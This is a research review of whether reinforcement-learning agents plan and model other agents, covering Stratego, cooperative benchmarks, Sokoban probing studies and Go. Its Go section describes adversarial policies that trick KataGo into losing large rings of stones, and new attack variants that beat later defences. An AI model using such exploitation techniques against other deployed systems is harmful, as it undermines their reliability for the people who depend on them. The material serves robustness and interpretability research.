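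Ataraxos adds lookahead to self-play. After training the network that chooses moves, Sokota and colleagues trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, using self-play games in which their identities were known. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from this network, tries candidate moves in each, and plays the games forward for up to 40 moves with its own policy choosing for both sides. It averages the estimated outcomes and shifts its move probabilities towards the better candidates. Deeper searches with more simulated games made it stronger.

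In these simulations, Ataraxos always plays against itself. Sokota and colleagues point out that the resulting values approximate self-play values whatever policy the actual opponent follows. They did randomly switch off parts of the belief network during training so that it would work better in positions that only humans reach. But although Ataraxos has built-in planning and a built-in model of the hidden pieces, it has no model of the individual it is playing, and would not learn, for example, that Niemeijer bluffed more than most players.

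Training changed as well as search, so search can't be credited with the whole improvement over DeepNash. Updates were larger and more heavily regularised early on and smaller later, and training used about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and 1/30 of its self-play games. In one test of the training method, Sokota and colleagues took a version already weakened by a smaller training set-up and replaced its learned starting arrangements with random ones. Progress flattened, which they attribute partly to the move network learning bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces. If they are right, the move network contains beliefs about hidden pieces even without a belief network attached.

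Plain self-play has continued to do well in hidden-information games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play a real-time strategy game using only wins and losses as feedback. Training took a week on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It did so without an engineered opponent model, although the network may have learned to predict opponents on its own.

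### How often cooperative agents need their memory

An agent needs memory to infer anything about a co-player from that player's past behaviour. If agents without memory do just as well, the task does not reward such inference. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do in 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks for cooperative agents. A Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard formal description of a team whose members each see only part of the situation.

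They trained agents with two common algorithms and ten random seeds, comparing recurrent networks with reactive ones that see only the current observation. Most of their six diagnostics use conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which measures how much X reveals about Y once Z is known:

- the difference in reward between recurrent and reactive agents;
- how much an agent's memory reveals about its action beyond its current observation, I(H; A | O);
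- how much the current observation reveals about the action, I(O; A);
- how much one agent's private history and observation reveal about a teammate's action beyond the teammate's own;
- how strongly two agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other, given what both can see;
- how much one agent's past reveals about a teammate's next action beyond the teammate's own past.

Tessera and colleagues then shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recomputed the information measures, and counted a property as present if the real value exceeded the average shuffled value.

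| Benchmark | Memory improves reward | Teammate's information predicts actions | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple movement and signalling tasks) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 (StarCraft-style combat) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robot bodies with shared control) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
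| Hanabi (a card game of hints) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (shared cooking) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory significantly improved reward in only 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%), yet in all 37 the recurrent agents' memories carried information about their actions that the current observation did not. This fits the warning from research on language networks that a network may not use the information it encodes. A probe could find a lot of information about the past in an agent that would play just as well without it.

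The 43% still overstates the case for reactive play. Agents in Overcooked V1 see the full state of the game, so memory could do little to help them, and without its five layouts the figure is 16 of 32, or 50%. Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in Hanabi to the algorithms, which failed to use memory well. Ataraxos's training and search methods set new records when applied to Hanabi.

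The 26 scenarios in which a teammate's information helped to predict an agent's actions are weaker evidence for the other side than they appear. Each agent chooses its actions from its own history alone, so a teammate's history could add nothing if the measurement accounted perfectly for the agent's own. A positive score may therefore come from imperfect estimates of what the agent remembered. Noise alone can also often push a score above the average shuffled value, and Tessera and colleagues credited a scenario if any agent under any training set-up exceeded that value. They say that the measures capture statistical dependence, not causes.

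What agents learn seems to depend heavily on what they cannot observe. In one MPE task, a speaker sees the goal and guides a listener through a narrow message channel, and memory helped more there than in any other task in the suite. In another, goal information is available at every step, and the agents made little use of their histories even though they had recurrent networks. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, an earlier position paper by the same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), argues that cooperative agents often succeed through simple conventions that use neither observations nor memory. In its case study, such conventions failed with partners that did not adapt, an instance of the co-adaptation already described. The same networks learned to respond to what they observed when the task required it.

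### Superhuman Go programs and a very weak opponent

In Go, both players see the whole board, and the equilibrium guarantee applies. A player using an equilibrium strategy and taking each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. Wang and colleagues tested how close a superhuman program comes to this by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves with a tree search guided by a neural network.

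"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could not read the weights of KataGo's network, but it could query the network, and its own search did so to predict KataGo's moves. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo's search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. With no search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. At 4,096 visits per move, where it plays well beyond the level of the best humans, it lost 97%. In smaller tests of 50 games, it lost 82% at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

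The adversary loses to human amateurs, but a Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

These results seriously weaken the practical version of the equilibrium argument. Self-play made KataGo stronger than any human but did not bring it close to an unexploitable policy. The attack also shows that opponent modelling can help an exploiter. An earlier adversary, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, won 15% of games against a victim using eight visits when it modelled the victim as having no search, and 88% when it simulated the victim's search exactly. The later ring-capturing adversary gained nothing from the more accurate model in tests up to 128 visits, probably because its trick already worked so well.

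KataGo predicted little of this. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate fell from 91% to under 1% within two moves, returned to over 99% four moves later, and swung three more times before KataGo lost the ring at move 273.

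KataGo plans using a search that engineers built into it. Its network also learned to predict the opponent's next move as an extra training task, but KataGo doesn't use that prediction to choose moves. Its planning has two faults that probably reinforce each other. The search simulates the opponent as if it played like KataGo, and it scores the resulting positions with a network that misjudges ring-shaped groups. Commenting on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer mainly blames the second fault, because these groups are so rare in self-play that the network has too few examples to learn them well. Even an exact prediction of the adversary's next move would not help much if KataGo still scored a doomed ring as safe.

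Defences have not removed the weakness. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences by training new adversaries against each.

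| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 91%, by a trick without rings | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same, against a separately trained adversary | 81%, falling to 4% | 512, rising to 4,096 |
| A transformer in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

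Training on ring positions and alternating rounds of attack and defence both protected KataGo well against attacks it had seen, but not against new variants, which human players find no harder to handle than the old ones. The transformer, trained only on games against itself, also lost to the ring attack, so the weakness is probably not specific to one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because an agent that only meets an opponent with the same strength and reasoning has little reason to explore unusual positions. They suggest that training against a varied population might work better.

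In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. The report describes the deciding game as a quiet contest for territory in which Shin avoided fights. Given that handicap, the result is poor evidence of a blind spot.

### Predictions for probes and for strangers

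If strong play needs no opponent model, a probe on a trained agent should find little about its co-player beyond what the visible state and recent moves reveal, and the same probe trained on raw observations should do about as well. In games with hidden pieces, a probe may well recover what those pieces are likely to be, because even equilibrium play can depend on that. But it should not find a lasting record of whether this opponent bluffs often or plays cautiously. If it did, changing that record should have little effect on the agent's moves.

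If strong play needs no model of the opponent, an agent close to equilibrium should hold its own against unfamiliar opponents, as Ataraxos did against visitors to the world championship. An agent that has only learned to beat copies of itself should fail against them, and KataGo's losses suggest that it may lose even to a weak opponent that plays strangely. Most training runs aren't guaranteed to reach equilibrium, so failure should be more common. It would count against this view if an agent with no built-in opponent-modelling module learned an unfamiliar opponent's habits during play and used them to win more than its usual policy would.

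## The case that hard tasks produce planning without other agents

On the third view, training can produce planning without other agents when the agent cannot undo its mistakes, when rewards arrive many steps after the actions that earn them, and when situations vary too much to memorise. Under these conditions, the agent cannot rely on trying a move and taking it back, judging it by what happens next, or reusing a stored response, so working out consequences in advance becomes much more valuable. The strongest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle that an agent plays alone.

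### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free, and the player can't pull boxes. The levels in the studies below have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

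A much smaller puzzle shows why the game is hard. The agent can walk around the outside of these nine squares, but the box has to stay inside them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | wall | floor |
| **3** | wall | wall | target |

The box has to travel two squares right and two squares down. Pushing it right and pushing it down both bring it one square closer to the target, so a rule such as "push the box towards the target" does not determine which push to make. But a push down leaves the box permanently stuck on A2. Walls to the right and below stop it moving in those directions, and they also stop the agent standing where it would need to be to push the box left or up. The only solution is right, right, down, down. Here the agent can detect the problem by looking one push ahead, but with four boxes in the way of one another, a mistake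 that makes the puzzle unsolvable may only become apparent many pushes later.

Memorising levels is not a realistic alternative to planning. Even on an 8 × 8 board with no inner walls, four identical boxes and an agent can be arranged in about 38 million ways, and the four targets can be placed in about 635,000. The researchers also test their agents on levels not used in training.

### Several rounds of computation per move

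*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network used in most of this work. It is a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that later studies examined, each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board, so what the network learns about pushing a box right in one corner also works in the others.

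Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Information can spread across several squares during these nine successive layer updates. The agent is model-free, so it has to learn any planning it does.

Guez and colleagues argued from behaviour that these agents plan. The agents learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and did better with more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network solves 4.7% more levels when it processes the first view of the board ten times before moving. Earlier work by the same group found that the agent often pauses for a few steps without being made to.

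We would expect a planner to benefit from extra time, but the benefit does not prove that a network is planning. In a network where information mostly travels one square per update, a few more updates might help simply by letting information about a distant wall reach the box's position. Researchers had to examine the network's internal workings to tell these explanations apart.

### Reading a plan from the agent's memory

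Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and then tested it against their three requirements for planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them. They guessed that an agent planning on a grid would keep track of two facts about each square:

- **Agent Approach Direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
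- **Box Push Direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, which way the next push will go.

In the nine-square puzzle, the correct box labels before the first move are "right" at A1 and B1, "down" at C1 and C2, and "never" everywhere else. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game ended.

The probes were deliberately small. One kind used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square in question. With five possible answers (four directions and "never"), it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The other kind also used the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares and had 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games on other levels. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they used macro F1, which scores each answer separately and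 averages the results, so that a probe cannot do well by always predicting "never".

Probes on the agent's memory did far better than probes on the raw board in all three layers. This comparison is less demanding than it may sound, because the baseline probes were given only one square or a 3 × 3 patch, which is too little to predict a box's route. Beating them shows that the network brings information from across the board to each square, which it could do without planning. The more telling result is that adding the neighbouring squares barely improved the probes on the agent's memory. The agent seems to store its intentions for a square at that square, so the researchers could draw the decoded arrows on the board and watch them change.

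The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two halves met, and several routes grew at once. In some levels, an obvious but impossible short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it before the agent had pushed the box. In others, the agent switched which box it would push to which target. Bush and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples show that the agent sometimes revises bad plans, but not how often.

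The researchers also averaged results over 1,000 games in which they forced the agent to stand still for its first five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks of computation. With each tick, the decoded plans tended to match the agent's later moves more closely. The board did not change during the pause, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation. The timing during training is consistent with this. Over the first 50 million steps, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read its plans well.

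### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one of the boxes to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter route in both types of level.

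The researchers then edited the agent's memory while it played. On squares along the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never". On the first square of the long route, they added its direction for moving along that route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type and repeated the experiment with five trained probes and five random ones.

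| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | Agent-Shortcut, random probes | Box-Shortcut, trained probes | Box-Shortcut, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The Agent-Shortcut results have the highest success rates, but the Box-Shortcut result at the third layer is cleaner evidence. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, five random probes averaged 27.8% success at the third layer with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so at least one of them must have worked in most levels. Disturbing the squares along the short path is apparently sometimes enough to keep the agent off it. In the Box-Shortcut levels, random edits at the third layer almost never produced the long route, while edits with trained probes did so four times out of five. The decoded arrows also moved to the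 long route after the edit, as they should if the agent had adopted a new plan instead of stumbling onto a different path.

Extra ticks are not essential. A version with nine layers and one tick per move, as in an ordinary recurrent network, solved 94.2% of unseen levels. Probes and edits gave similar results, although the edits had to be four times as strong. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of planning in a network without recurrence. Its plans for boxes became clearer up to about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and its plans for its own steps up to about the sixteenth, as if it planned the boxes' movements before its own.

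AI research agents have partly checked these findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of them a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, but withheld the paper and internet access. On average, the team rediscovered 8.33 of the paper's 11 findings, or 75.8%. It did best at finding readable plans and worse at showing how the agent builds and uses them, and it missed that routes grow from both ends. This was not an independent replication, since Chung also worked on the original study and the question pointed the team towards planning. Still, the result suggests that the plans are fairly easy to find, even without knowing which probes Bush and colleagues used.

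### How the weights build and abandon a route

Taufeeque and colleagues went further and traced much of the planning to particular weights. They studied a DRC agent of the same size, trained for two billion steps, and inspected all 96 channels in its three layers by hand. The plan was visible in many channels without a probe. One channel is active on exactly the squares from which the agent will push a box right. Of the 96 channels, 59 carry the routes of boxes or of the agent, and they call these "path channels". Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others later ones, so the agent can store two plans for the same square if one box has to cross it now and another later in a different direction.

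Some kernels extend single arrows into routes. If "push right" is active on a square, one kernel activates it on the next square to the right, because the push would move the box there. Another kernel extends routes backwards from the target, and weaker kernels let routes turn corners. The weights therefore encode how a push moves a box, which is part of a model of the environment, although nobody explicitly trained the network to learn one.

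The nine-square puzzle shows how this works. The following is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which a route grows by one square per step:

| Step | Route along the top | Route down the left side |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "right" at A1, "down" at C2 | "down" at A1 |
| 1 | "right" at B1, "down" at C1; the two halves meet | "down" at A2 |
| 2 | complete | reaches the wall at A3, where "down" becomes negative |
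| 3 | complete | "down" at A2 becomes negative |
| 4 | complete | "down" at A1 weakens |

At the start, "right" and "down" are equally strong on the box's square, at 1.0 each. By step 4, the negative signal from the wall has travelled back along the left-hand route and lowered "down" to 0.4. The two directions also suppress each other. If each loses half of the other's value, "right" becomes 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and "down" becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The agent pushes the box right and avoids the trap without first moving the box towards it.

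This pruning is the best available evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on 512 levels. They found moments when a planned square faded next to a negative one, and made the negative value positive. In the channels for later steps, this stopped the fading 85% of the time. In one large level, the same change made the network plan a route through a wall. In the channels for the next few steps, it worked only 49% of the time, perhaps because negative values there also do other things, such as suppressing rival directions.

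Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs its path channels. For each channel in a chosen group, they erased the value carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, they also erased 37 path channels picked at random, which reduced the share by 41.3%. Editing path channels also changed the agent's behaviour more reliably than using probes. Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to probes also picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

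The mechanism helps explain some of the agent's failures. On boards much larger than those in training, the signal fades before a long route is complete. Multiplying certain recurrent weights by 1.2 let the agent solve one 40 × 40 level that it had failed. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed largely the same structure.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimizer that uses the strength of a path channel to score routes in its search. In one test, they started the network with two partial routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. Training penalizes the agent for every step, but the network apparently favours whichever route connects first and most strongly. In normal play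 that is usually the shorter one, so the difference rarely matters.

Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how explicit an objective has to be. The network compares rival routes by a number, which goes beyond discarding bad ones by rule of thumb. But the number applies to single moves on single squares, and nobody has found a place where the network scores a whole plan. The conclusion that the agent plans is therefore better supported than the conclusion that it is a mesa-optimizer.

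A more serious limitation is that much of Sokoban's difficulty lies in choosing the order in which to move the boxes, while the known mechanism mainly explains how the network finds a route for each one. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. The DRC is also unusually well suited to this puzzle, because its memory is laid out as a map of the board and its kernel applies the same local rule everywhere, which is already close to a route-finding algorithm. The Sokoban results therefore show that a hard solitary task can produce planning in a suitable network, but not that hard tasks generally do.

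### Foraging in a large world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a less orderly environment called ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 arena of which the agent sees only a 9 × 11 window. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it gets the most reward when its health, food, water and energy are all above half. Each game uses a new arena. The agent's memory is a plain list of 512 numbers with no map-like layout, so finding planning here would answer the worry about the DRC's map-like memory.

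Trained agents first explored in widening loops and then returned by fairly direct routes to places where they had found food. They tended to avoid places where they had met predators and to favour places they had visited recently. A linear decoder could use an agent's memory to estimate its position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future.

This is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban work. The researchers trained the agents to report their position as well as to earn reward, and without that extra training signal, decoding fell to chance. An estimate of a future position also need not reflect a plan. If an agent tracks its current position and usually stays near the same few places, it already has a fair amount of information about where it will be 50 steps later. The main experiments did not test whether editing the agents' memory would change where they went, or look for routes that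 an agent had considered and rejected. The results show memory and sensible habits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mostly call the behaviour "planning-like", which is about right. The agent is also not entirely alone, because its world contains predators, though it doesn't compete with another learner.

### A theorem about general agents

A mathematical argument points in the same direction and does not depend on any particular network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long goals must have learned how its environment works. The environment has to meet several conditions:

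- It has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one.
- The agent has at least two actions.
- The probability P of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s never changes over time.
- The agent can get from every state to every other state by some sequence of actions.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For each goal, its probability of success only has to be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. From its choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

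|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.7 and the agent is 90% as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 sub-goals and 0.02 for goals of 1,001. For an agent only a tenth as successful as the best, the error is also at most about 0.02 if the goals have 10,001 sub-goals. An agent that has some success at very long goals must therefore have accurate information about its world, even if it often fails.

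The proof extracts this information by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot stands on an icy square, and a step to the right works 70% of the time. Its task is to try the step ten times, coming back after each attempt. It may aim either for at most r successes or for more than r, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A capable robot picks whichever is likelier:

1. With r = 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and "at most 6" has 35%, so the robot chooses "more than 6".
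2. With r = 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the robot switches.
3. The switch happens at 7 out of 10, so an observer can estimate the probability at 0.7 without ever seeing the robot take a step on the ice.

Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still worked well on average for agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an optimal agent of this kind, which fits the claim that distant rewards matter.

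The theorem proves that such an agent's policy encodes a model of the world, but, as Richens and colleagues make clear, it does not show that the agent uses that model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal would pass the same test, and one could extract the same model from it. No real network could store such a table for long goals in a large world, so planning is a plausible way to get the same results, but the proof does not require it.

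The conditions also fit games poorly. Most game-playing agents train for the single goal of winning, whereas the theorem needs agents that can handle many goals. Sokoban also breaks the last condition, because once the box is stuck on A2, the agent can never get back to the starting position. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible mistakes, which on this view are one of the main reasons to plan.

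Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could "explain away" theories that trace abilities such as planning to social complexity, including Dunbar's. An animal that had to succeed at simple navigation tasks on its first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a world model even with no rivals or allies. Social life therefore isn't necessary for a world model, though it could still have supplied most of the pressure that drove the evolution of primate brains.

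*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state, provided that they are more than half as successful as the best possible agent. For agents that do not act at random, a much smaller set of goals is enough. But in the proof for partial observation, the agent can pursue its goals by moving at random after its first choice, and may reach one without noticing, so it needs to know the odds but doesn't need to work out a route. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might make the result false.

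### Co-players as part of the environment

These theorems never mention other agents, but a co-player with a fixed policy can count as part of the environment. Let μ(b | s) be the probability that the co-player takes action b in state s, and let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability, under the rules of the game, that the two actions lead to state s′. The agent then faces the transition probabilities

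P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

If the runner's policy is fixed, the chaser faces transition probabilities as constant as those of an icy floor. Suppose the runner in the chase game heads left 70% of the time from a certain square. The next state includes the runner's new position, so anyone who recovers the transition probabilities, P, also recovers the 70%. If a chaser meets the theorem's conditions, with a new game starting after each catch or escape, its policy must contain a model of this runner. It has learned about the runner in the same way as it would learn about ice, without an arms race.

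The argument weakens when the chaser meets many different runners. If a runner's type stays fixed during play, the chaser can't get from a state with a cautious runner to one with a reckless runner, so the condition that every state is reachable fails. The theorem would apply again if the runner's type could change during play, but then the type is a hidden part of the state, and only Cifuentes's version covers that case.

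The condition that probabilities never change fails when co-players learn, because P then depends on the agent's own policy, as in the P_π of Trivedi and colleagues. Counting the runner's network weights as part of the state might restore constant probabilities, but the chaser can't see those weights, and the runner might never return to an earlier version of itself. Cifuentes's extension also assumes constant probabilities, so neither theorem establishes what an agent must know about an opponent that learns.

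The experimental evidence is thin. Bush and colleagues ran a preliminary study of a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the agent using a fixed search program. A probe could decode little of the agent's path through the rest of the game. Probes for its path over the next 16 steps did better but still scored fairly low. The decoded paths led towards nearby pills or towards ghosts that the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. Moving ghosts may make long plans less useful, but the game also keeps refilling the maze with food, so the agent has no fixed end to plan for. Bush and colleagues reported no edits to the agent's memory and did not test whether the agent predicts the ghosts.

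### Changing the task and changing the company

If the task produces the planning, making Sokoban easier should make planning disappear. An agent that could pull boxes as well as push them could recover from most mistakes, and one trained on the same fifty levels could memorise them. Even with the same network, both agents should form weaker plans, prune blocked routes less and benefit less from extra time. Bush and colleagues leave the effect of the environment for future work, so the three conditions remain a reasonable but untested explanation of the Sokoban result.

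Co-players should matter only through the difficulty they add. A runner that dodges would be no different in principle from a gate that opens and shuts at the same moments, and a chaser that can plan around one should be able to plan around the other. Its plans may well include the runner's next moves, just as a Sokoban agent's plans include where the boxes will go. But a single-agent puzzle should produce just as much lookahead if its mistakes are as serious, its rewards as distant and its situations as varied.

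## Do cooperating agents represent their partners?

One of the three views predicts that agents trained with varied partners will store information about each one. Another predicts that conventions and reactions to the visible state of the game will be enough for teamwork. The third predicts that agents will keep track of a partner only where doing so earns reward.

### Three agents and three landmarks

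In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks on a flat surface. At each of 25 time steps, the team loses reward for the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, and for every collision. The agents do best with one on each landmark, but no rule assigns them to particular landmarks. Each agent sees the landmarks and the other two agents. A network with two hidden layers and no memory turns this observation into a movement.

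The researchers then froze the agents and trained a separate linear probe for each time step to predict which landmark each partner would end up covering. In the extended version of the paper, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), accuracy on the first hidden layer ranged from 55% to 80% and rose during the game, compared with 33% for guessing. On the raw observations, the probe did little better than guessing. The observations must contain the same information, because they are the hidden layer's only input. But a linear probe cannot by itself compare distances to find the landmark closest to a partner, so the hidden layer apparently computes part of this comparison.

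The study does not compare the trained layer with an untrained one, so it is unclear how much of this the network learned. The 33% baseline is also too low. The same layer encodes the agent's own destination, and an agent heading for landmark 2 probably has partners heading for 1 and 3. A probe that could read only the agent's own destination would therefore name a given partner's landmark correctly up to half the time, and the lowest accuracies are not far above 50%. Accuracy is highest at the end of the game, when a partner is often already standing near its landmark.

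To test how the agents perform with unfamiliar partners, Matiisen and colleagues put one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, named after a sitcom character who always insists on the same seat. Each Sheldon agent goes straight to a fixed landmark. They do this very reliably, so the team's success depends almost entirely on whether the trained agent takes the one remaining landmark. The table gives the results of one typical training run.

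| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: share of the team's successful games in which it covered this landmark | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Agent 1: success when only this landmark was free | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2: share of successful games | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 2: success when only this one was free | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3: share of successful games | 1% | 0% | 99% |
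| Agent 3: success when only this one was free | 5% | 2% | 78% |

When agent 3 played with the partners it had trained with, the team covered all three landmarks in 48% of games. With two Sheldon agents, agent 3 did much better than that if they left it landmark 3, and almost always failed if they left it either of the others. This is a clear case of co-adaptation. The three agents had divided the landmarks among themselves during training, and each had learned little beyond covering its own.

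Agents can carry information about where their partners are going and still fail when the partners go somewhere new. Part of the explanation is that the two results come from differently trained agents. When agents have favourite landmarks, a probe can score well by always predicting the favourite. Matiisen and colleagues therefore measured decoding on agents trained with the team order shuffled in every game. The order determines where each partner's position appears in the observation, so shuffling prevents an agent from relying on the first-listed partner always going to landmark 1. The agents in the table were trained without shuffling.

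However, both results could be true of the same agent. The extended version points out that an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner goes to which of the others. Agent 3's landmark was practically always free during training, so the agent had no reason to make its choice depend on its partners. It also had almost no practice at covering landmark 2. Such an agent could compute exactly where its partners were going and still not have learned to respond to that information. Probes did worse on the second hidden layer, which is closer to the output, so the network may discard some of what it computes about partners before the agent acts.

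The extended version compares four ways of training the agents, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Success with partners from training | Success with Sheldon agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 31% |
| Several alternative policies for each agent | 61% | 30% |
| Order shuffled in every game | 43% | 40% |
| One network shared by all three agents | 33% | 38% |

Giving each agent several alternative policies was meant to expose its partners to more variety, but it did not help with unfamiliar partners because each policy still came to favour particular landmarks. Shuffling nearly closed the gap, though agents then worked somewhat less well with familiar partners. The shuffled agents succeeded with Sheldon agents 40% of the time, while an agent that picked a landmark at random and always reached it would succeed a third of the time. This is only modest evidence that the shuffled agents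 use what they encode about their partners, although the real margin is probably larger because agents often fail to reach the landmark they are aiming for.

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020), from the same research group, tied reward directly to what another agent could see. The idea came from chimpanzee research in which low-ranking animals got more food when a dominant animal could not see some of it. The agent earned 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant agent's field of view and lost 1,000 for eating food inside it. The best version took 93% of the safe food and left 99% of the risky food, and a linear probe could tell from its activations whether the dominant agent saw the food. This depends on where the dominant agent stands and which way it faces, so the task tests geometry as much as any understanding of others.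 Labash and colleagues call the ability "level 0" perspective taking, because their agent needed thousands of practice games for a problem that children and chimpanzees solve without training.

### Partners with different strengths

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent learns about a particular partner during a game, which neither of the studies above did. It used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward for each soup they deliver. The learning agent was a plain recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers. In the first third of training it also earned small rewards for steps such as putting onions in the pot, but it was never rewarded for predicting its partner.

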